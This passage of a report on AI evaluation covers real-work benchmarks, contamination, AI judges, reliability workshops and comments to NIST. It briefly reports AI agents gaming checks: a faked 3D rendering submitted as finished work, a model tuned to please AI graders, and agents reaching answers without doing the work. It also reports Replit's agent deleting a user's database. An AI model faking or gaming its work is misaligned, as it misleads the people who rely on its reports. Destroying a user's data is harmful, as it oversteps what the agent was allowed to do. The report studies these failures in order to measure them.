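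Some of the increase came from a better setup for the agents. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the researchers gave the newer agents a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours of computing time per project. A second agent criticized each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it. A company can set up its agents the same way, so the higher rate fairly measures what was possible, but it doesn't show how much the models alone improved.

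Even with these additions, a client could hand over 15.8% of the work only if they knew in advance which projects the agent could do. Without a good way to tell, somebody would have to inspect all 240 results to find the 38 acceptable ones.

The three designs differ in ways that affect how to read their results:

| | Epoch | METR | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | A research organization's own tasks | Bug fixes in three software projects | Freelance projects in many fields |
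| Size | 11 tasks in October | 296 patches | 240 projects |
| Standard | Everything Epoch expects from an employee | Good enough to merge | At least as good as a paid freelancer's work |
| Chance to revise | No human feedback | No feedback | Feedback from a second AI agent in 2026 |
| Main result | No model met the standard on any task | Maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests | The best agent succeeded on 15.8% of projects |

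All three are slower and more expensive than ordinary benchmarks because people judge the finished work against a standard used in practice.

### Why a benchmark score can mislead

SWE-bench Verified measures whether code passes certain tests, but readers take its score as a measure of whether an agent can fix bugs. METR's study estimates how much the two differ. In the Oxford trial, scores on medical exam questions also failed to predict how well people did with a chatbot's help.

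Andrew Bean, who led that trial, also led *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a systematic review in which 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure an abstract quality, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that had no clear and agreed definition. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. *Measuring What Matters* also warns against reusing convenient material. For example, math exams written for students without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions may not show how it handles larger numbers.

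Epoch also reviews benchmarks, and in October 2026 it announced verdicts on eight. It verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough information to judge the other four. A benchmark can be flawed because its answer key contains errors, as in τ-bench, but one with a perfect answer key can still mislead in several ways.

Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve half of the problems in a test on its own, but has memorized the answers to 20% of them. It will get that 20% right and solve half of the remaining 80%, so it scores 60% instead of 50%. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its bugs and their fixes come from public projects. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) notes that OpenAI argued in February 2026 that contamination and flawed tests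 had made the benchmark a poor measure of progress among leading models.

Researchers can check for contamination by repeating a test with material too new for the models to have seen much of it. Mantell and Stewart describe such a check with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, which is nearly ten years old. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games on the original and 35% on the sequel, which came out in 2026. The sequel is easier at that setting, but the model clearly didn't depend only on what it had read about the original game.

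Using a model as the judge is cheaper than paying experts, but it can miss poor quality. The Decoder reports that AI judges on the Remote Labor Index gave the newer agents scores about 2.5 to 3 times too high. At that rate, GPT-5.5's true score of 6.3% would look like 16% to 19%, as good as the best agent's real result. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering of a 3D model, which a judge could catch only by opening the model and inspecting its shape.

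GPT-6.2 Astra has a mixed record with users. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it as very good at satisfying AI graders and poor at working out what a user wants. He quotes the media company Every, where nobody on the 30-person team loved the model after trying it on their own work, but he also quotes users who found it excellent for hard math problems. These are impressions rather than measurements. One possible explanation for the mixed record is that developers used AI graders in training and the model learned to produce what those graders score highly.

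Benchmark tasks usually specify exactly what the model should produce, whereas a manager may ask for "something on chip exports by Thursday". Mercor (2026), which makes benchmarks of professional work, found that models scored higher overall after it wrote clearer task specifications. Mercor considers the new version fairer, which is reasonable, because a model shouldn't fail for misreading an instruction that experts would also misread. Epoch criticized OSWorld, a test of computer use, partly because its results often depended on how a model interpreted ambiguous instructions.

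Removing all ambiguity from the instructions would also remove part of the job, though. A good compromise is to omit only information the model can find as an employee would, by searching old emails or asking a colleague. A model that fails such a task has failed at something that matters in an office. If the information doesn't exist anywhere, the result depends mostly on luck.

The freelance marketplace Upwork tested three models on 322 real jobs and counted a job as complete only if the work met every important criterion. But People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* points out that Upwork included only fixed-price jobs with a clearly defined scope. Leaving out open-ended jobs makes grading fairer, but the results apply only to work that is probably the easiest to automate.

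Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that the self-contained projects in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations, leave out what happens between tasks, such as attending meetings and building trust with clients. A model could do well on every project in such a test and still be unable to do the job.

### How much weight the real-work tests deserve

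The tests based on real work also have weaknesses, including their small size. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a guessed standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the margin of error on the average gap over 11 tasks would be about 17 points. That is as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 17 points.

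Astra did better on other tests of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI chose which results to publish, and Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered only 113. Even so, Epoch's test does not show that Fable is better at office work in general. A law firm or an engineering company might find that Astra does better on its own tasks.

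Epoch's graders know the house style, so they are good judges of whether Epoch could publish a chart, but another organization might accept a chart they would reject. In one October task, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic crowded with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Most people would probably prefer the designer's version, but many companies publish crowded charts. Graders may also recognize a model's writing or design and judge it more harshly or more leniently than a colleague's.

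The employee standard is also strict because it requires a model to do the whole task alone. Work that fails this standard can still save time. If a report takes an employee ten hours to write and correcting a model's draft takes four, the draft saves six hours, even though Epoch would count it as a failure. But if the draft contains an error like the faulty token budget, finding it and repeating the experiment could take longer than starting from scratch. A manager would most like to know how long the corrections take, but none of the three tests measures this.

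Progress on these tests has also been fast. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model with more than 40 parameters. He counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result in practice, and the AI failed all of them. By November, Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's rubric items on average.

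The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now uses AI every day for part of its chart-making. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always look unable to do the job, no matter how much of it they already do.

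## Workshops and the research agenda on reliability

Researchers often report failures of foundation models at workshops, which are one-day meetings held alongside large conferences. Since 2023, several workshop series have invited papers on hallucination, distribution shift and other threats to reliability. Their topics have mostly followed developments elsewhere. Hardly any of the papers in one edition's proceedings studied a system in use.

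### From a proposal to a poster session

ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted 44 workshops in July 2026. Teams of up to eight organizers had to submit a two-page proposal with a timetable and a list of speakers five months earlier. The call for proposals favored new themes over long-running series and advised against inviting the "usual suspects", popular speakers who appear in proposals on any subject (ICML, 2026).

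The two workshop chairs chose among 247 proposals without outside reviewers. Neu and Paquette (2026) explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that one of them read each proposal and removed those with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, which left about 70. The chairs then compared proposals on similar topics, and they acknowledge that some of their final decisions reflected personal taste.

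The successful organizers publish a call for papers and recruit reviewers, who typically have two to four weeks to complete their reviews. Papers are short, often four pages, and reviewers don't have to read the appendices. Most workshops are "non-archival", which means they publish no formal proceedings and authors can submit the same work to a journal or a main conference. At the workshop, a few authors give talks and the others present posters.

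The choice of workshops probably has the most influence on research, because it determines which topics get a workshop. Agentic AI was the most fashionable topic, and at least 60 of the 247 proposals (24%) had some variation of the term in the title. The chairs, Neu and Paquette, say they accepted only a handful of these to leave space for other topics. The topic is still prominent, with "agent" or "agentic" in the titles of eight of the 44 accepted workshops (18%).

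Researchers have little time to act on a call for papers, which limits its influence. Organizers published the call for the ICML workshop *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* (2026) on March 20 with a deadline of April 24, which they later extended to May 8. Few people can design and finish a study in five to seven weeks, so most submissions were probably already under way. An annual series gives more notice, but ICML prefers new themes, so a series may not return. Eight of the 2026 workshops are labeled as second or third editions, and none as a later one.

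Organizers also influence what the audience hears, mainly by choosing the invited speakers. The Foundation Models in the Wild workshop at ICLR 2025, another main conference, had eight 30-minute invited talks, four hours in total, and ten six-minute talks on submitted papers, one hour in total.

Personal connections can determine who is invited to speak at workshops. *Reports of the Workshops Held at the 2026 AAAI Conference* (Abbasi-Asl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on business agents whose organizers found well-known speakers through the personal network of a steering committee member, who also gave one of the seven talks. The talks still included criticism. In "AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken", Daniel Kang gave examples of agents that produced correct answers without doing the work.

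Prizes are usually too small to change what a laboratory works on. At the 2024 Foundation Models in the Wild workshop at ICML, a sponsor gave $10,000 in computing credits, which the organizers divided into four prizes, including one for a reviewer.

### Four series and their topics

I Can't Believe It's Not Better is the workshop series most directly concerned with failure. In its *Call for Papers* (2023), the organizers opposed "leaderboard-ism" and sought surprising or negative results about foundation models. They gave awards for the most surprising negative result and the best-explained paper. The 2025 edition covered deep learning in real-world applications, and the April 2026 edition covered the limitations of language models.

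The workshop Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, held at ICLR (2024) and ICML (2025), covers ethics and fairness as well as reliability. Foundation Models in the Wild focuses on adapting models to practical work. The newest series, Assessing and Improving Reliability of Foundation Models in the Real World (AIR-FM), met in January 2026. In AAAI's *Call for Papers*, the workshop's organizers asked for work on problems including overconfidence, hallucination, sensitivity to prompt wording, and noisy sensors.

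The other three series have had more than one edition, so their calls show how the topics changed:

| Series | Stayed | Entered | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better, 2023 to 2025 | Negative results, safety | Failures in fields such as healthcare and robotics, distribution shift, hardware limits | Foundation models as the main subject |
| I Can't Believe It's Not Better, 2025 to 2026 | Negative results, computing limits | Reasoning, agents, hallucination | Distribution shift, poor data labels |
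| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, 2024 to 2025 | Causes of unreliability, benchmarks, theoretical guarantees | Real-time monitoring, models that compute for longer before answering, tests with few human labels | Hallucination, prompt sensitivity, self-consistency |
| Foundation Models in the Wild, 2024 to 2025 | Hallucination, use outside the training distribution, cost and speed | Multi-step reasoning, agents, retrieval-augmented generation | Alignment of models with superhuman abilities |

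A topic dropped from a workshop's call may still have been welcome, because the organizers presented their lists as incomplete. Hallucination disappeared from one workshop series and entered another, so its absence from a single call is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

The workshop series Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models and Foundation Models in the Wild share organizers, so their calls for papers are not independent evidence of what researchers consider important. Huaxiu Yao of the University of North Carolina helped organize both editions of both series, and several other people organized one series and spoke at the other. The 2024 calls open with almost the same sentence. When agents or long reasoning appear in several calls, this may partly reflect the interests of a small group.

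None of the four series listed narrow permissions or undo functions as a topic, even though these largely determined how much damage the coding agents at Replit and PocketOS could do. They also didn't list whether people follow a model's good advice, which was a major problem in Penda's clinics and in the Oxford trial. AIR-FM invited specialists in human-computer interaction, who might study this. The 2025 interest in real-time monitoring could cover hosted models that change without notice.

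*DAIH*, a healthcare workshop held at COLM in October 2026, invited papers on how clinicians work with models, how models perform when the hospital or the patients change, and how to monitor a model after launch. It also had a separate track for case reports, including negative results from real deployments.

*Combining Theory and Benchmarks* sought mathematical guarantees of performance. One technique in its call for papers is conformal prediction. A developer tests a model on past cases and chooses a cutoff so that the set of answers scoring above it includes the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The model can then give a new user a set of answers with the same 90% guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the past ones, and a hospital that has just replaced its scanner can't assume they do.

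Research funding may have shaped that workshop before anyone wrote the call for papers. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) is a company's account of an event that its own employee helped organize. Several organizers also worked in a program on mathematical guarantees for AI run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. A DARPA manager gave a keynote that highlighted Kitware's part in the program. Researchers with years of funding for a topic will probably keep working on it with or without a workshop.

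### What the accepted papers studied

The 2025 I Can't Believe It's Not Better workshop is a good test of whether a call for real-world failures produces papers about them. The organizers asked authors to describe in each full paper a practical use, a solution from the research literature, the disappointing outcome, and an investigation of why the solution failed. *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025), published by Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, contains 14 of the accepted papers.

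The table below counts each paper once, by the main result in its abstract. A paper counts as a live deployment if the researchers tested a service already available to users, and as a method if its main contribution is a new model or training technique. The remaining papers test existing models, datasets or ways of evaluating them.

| Main subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Live deployment | 1 | Attacks on image-recognition services in the cloud |
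| Benchmark or other test of existing models | 9 | Forecasts of cloud-computing data |
| Method | 4 | A fire detector for enclosed parking areas |

Some classifications are debatable. One paper proposes simple rules for predicting changes in networks, but it is classified as a benchmark paper because its main result is that these rules match or beat complex models on standard tests. Reclassifying it would not change the number of live deployments. That number would be zero if a live deployment also required people to be using the system's output for real work, because the research on the cloud services only tested attacks on them.

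Several of the benchmark papers are still useful to companies. In one, simple linear methods consistently beat well-known foundation models at forecasting cloud-computing data, and some of the models suddenly produced erratic forecasts. Another tested the language models that developers use to judge whether answers are safe. Changing only the style of the answers increased a judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. This is a reason for caution about any safety score that depends on an AI judge, including the scores for the customer-service agents in Princeton's study.

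AIR-FM shows a similar pattern, judging by paper titles, which are weaker evidence than abstracts. Of the 23 papers on AAAI's accepted papers page, six have titles about uncertainty, confidence or calibration. Only one title names a specific industry, autonomous driving, and none refers to a trial or a system in use.

Studies of live systems are probably rare because they are slow and need permission. The Kenyan trial needed a network of clinics and thousands of patients, while a student can run a benchmark in a few days. Companies also have little reason to let outsiders publish their failures.

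DAIH removes one obstacle by letting hospitals submit four-page case reports about what went wrong without presenting a new method. But reviewers must not know who wrote a submission, and a detailed account of one hospital's patients and software may be easy to recognize even without its name. According to the call, case reports could be presented only as posters, while research papers could also be selected for talks.

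### Do workshops lead or follow?

The workshops' calls for papers mostly followed developments in the field. Foundation Models in the Wild first listed agents as a topic in 2025, but its 2024 program included a talk on training agents to control devices, and τ-bench tested customer-service agents that same year. ICML's workshop on failures of agents took place a year after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database. The workshop's organizers wanted researchers to find the smallest reproducible trigger for each failure and to verify any repair.

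Individual papers have sometimes raised problems well before they were widely debated. *I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB)*, by Buchanan, Feng and colleagues, lists a December 2023 talk on benchmark contamination. The researchers behind the talk compared GPT models' success on programming and math problems released at different times. They found that success depended on a problem's release date and on how often it appeared on GitHub, a code-sharing site, which they considered strong evidence of contamination. More than two years later, OpenAI gave contamination as one reason it no longer relied on SWE-bench Verified.

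A poster at the same workshop studied invented references, six months after a judge fined two lawyers for submitting them in Mata v. Avianca. Ayush Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly asked a language model, in separate sessions, who had written a given article. The model often named different authors each time if the article was invented, but tended to name the same ones if it was real. The method could give users some warning of a fake reference without checking a database, but it was only partly reliable.

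Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the poster's authors, later co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an influential paper that the organizers of the 2026 workshop cited in their call. The poster may have led to that paper, but Kalai might have written it anyway.

The Reversal Curse, another result presented at the 2023 workshop, also appeared at a main conference, ICLR, in 2024. The paper had been public since September 2023, before the workshop. The researchers found that a model trained on a fact in one direction often couldn't use it in the other. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

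Workshops may also bring together people who later collaborate on larger works. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, has the same title as one of the workshop series, and its authors include several organizers and speakers from that series and from Foundation Models in the Wild. The survey covers distribution shift, uncertainty, security and fairness. This overlap makes a connection likely, but it doesn't show whether the collaboration or the workshops came first.

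These examples can't show what would have happened without the workshops. ICML's selection process offers a better test, because the chairs considered about 70 proposals good enough but had room for only 44. Researchers could compare the number of papers published over the next two years on the accepted workshops' topics with the number on the topics of the roughly 26 that narrowly missed out. Faster growth in the accepted topics would be fairly good evidence that workshops steer research. But the chairs may have picked topics they expected to grow, so the comparison would also need to account for how fast each topic was growing beforehand.

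### The case for publishing failures

A useless technique can look good when nobody publishes failures. Suppose that 20 laboratories try a technique that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one sees an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If one laboratory does and only successes are published, readers will see one success and none of the 19 failures.

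Publishing failures also helps other people avoid repeating them. The organizers of the 2025 workshop argued that researchers usually discuss failures only within their own field, even when failures in other fields have the same causes. This seems right for distribution shift. A pathologist whose model fails on a new scanner and an engineer whose fire detector fails in a new garage may need similar tests, but they rarely read the same journals.

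Thin review is a serious problem for negative results, though, because they are harder to judge than positive ones. If a method works, the researchers must have implemented it at least roughly correctly, but if it fails, the method may be bad or the code may contain a bug. A reviewer with two weeks and a four-page paper can't easily tell which. The requirement to investigate the cause of a failure helps, because it makes bugs more likely to be found.

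Acceptance rates are a poor guide to how strict the review was. An AAAI workshop on education reported accepting 21 of its 60 submissions, or 35%. But 20 of the 60 had been withdrawn or rejected without review, so the workshop accepted slightly more than half of the 40 papers that reviewers saw.

The 2025 volume of the formal proceedings lists the paper about attacks on cloud services under the wrong title, "Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs", which belongs to a paper by Tomo Lazovich from the 2023 workshop. An engineer searching for evidence about such attacks could easily miss the 2025 paper.

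Another objection is that a prize for the most surprising failure encourages researchers to look for surprises. A hospital may learn more from a dull result, such as a model that loses five points of accuracy on every new scanner. Results about one model also become outdated quickly. A failure of GPT-4 in 2023 may not occur in current models, so a paper that explains the cause is likely to stay useful longer than one that only documents the failure.

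Workshops also can't do much about the incentives researchers face elsewhere. A non-archival paper usually counts for less in hiring than a main-conference paper, and main conferences accept new methods with high scores more readily than negative results. Researchers can resubmit workshop papers elsewhere, which reduces this disadvantage, but those most committed to a negative result still have to persuade an ordinary conference to accept it.

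The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal publication, has made some workshop papers harder to share. In October 2025, it stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, and it generally doesn't count a workshop's review as peer review. The rule affects papers that argue for a change in practice, which the workshops *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* and *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* had both invited, but not ordinary reports of failed experiments.

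In October 2026, arXiv also limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it described in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap in response to AI. The cap could delay workshop papers because their deadlines often fall close together. A student with three short papers would have to hold one back or ask a co-author to submit it, and might well hold back the one with a negative result. Workshops can still publish accepted papers on their own websites, as *Combining Theory and Benchmarks* does, but fewer people are likely to find them there than on arXiv.

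### From a preprint to a standards agency

On March 9, 2026, four months before ICML, the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents sent Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to NIST, the US standards agency. They argued that an unreliable agent is a security risk even if nobody attacks it. For example, an airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests is enforcing the airline's policy inconsistently. They recommended that companies set minimum reliability scores for agents before launch and retest them regularly, because providers often update their models.

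Three weeks later, they submitted Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), about draft guidelines for testing language models. NIST's earlier framework for managing AI risks treats reliability as a foundation of trustworthy AI, but the draft mainly covered what models can do. The researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate goal of testing and repeated runs a basic requirement. They also wanted testers to reword requests, record the model's confidence and publish transcripts, so that others could find violations that a final score doesn't show.

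Most of this advice is sound, but NIST would need to adapt some of it. The researchers offered their own protocol of five runs per task as an example, but so few runs make an agent look more consistent than it is unless testers correct for the bias. They also told NIST that the four dimensions of reliability are independent of capability. The dimensions measure something different from capability, but the overall reliability score on Princeton's own dashboard rises closely with accuracy.

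ICML later accepted the study for its main conference. The version described to NIST covered 14 models, and the accepted version by Rabanser and colleagues covered 15. The newest three came out in April and May 2026, so the researchers must have removed at least two older ones. Reviewers may have asked for more recent models, but the researchers had good reason to update the list anyway. The clearest outside correction came from the four readers who noticed the error in the consistency formula.

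Sending the results straight to NIST was faster than waiting for the conference, but the researchers themselves called those results preliminary. Waiting could have meant missing the limited period for public comments. NIST doesn't have to follow the comments it receives, and its guidelines on testing are voluntary.

The researchers also recommended an incident-reporting system for AI agents, modeled on the one that lets pilots and other aviation workers report safety problems anonymously. Such a system could collect failures that rarely become workshop papers. For example, an airline could report that its agent had refunded the wrong passenger without naming itself or showing that the failure was new or surprising. The airline would also have to report how many requests the agent had handled so that failure rates could be calculated.
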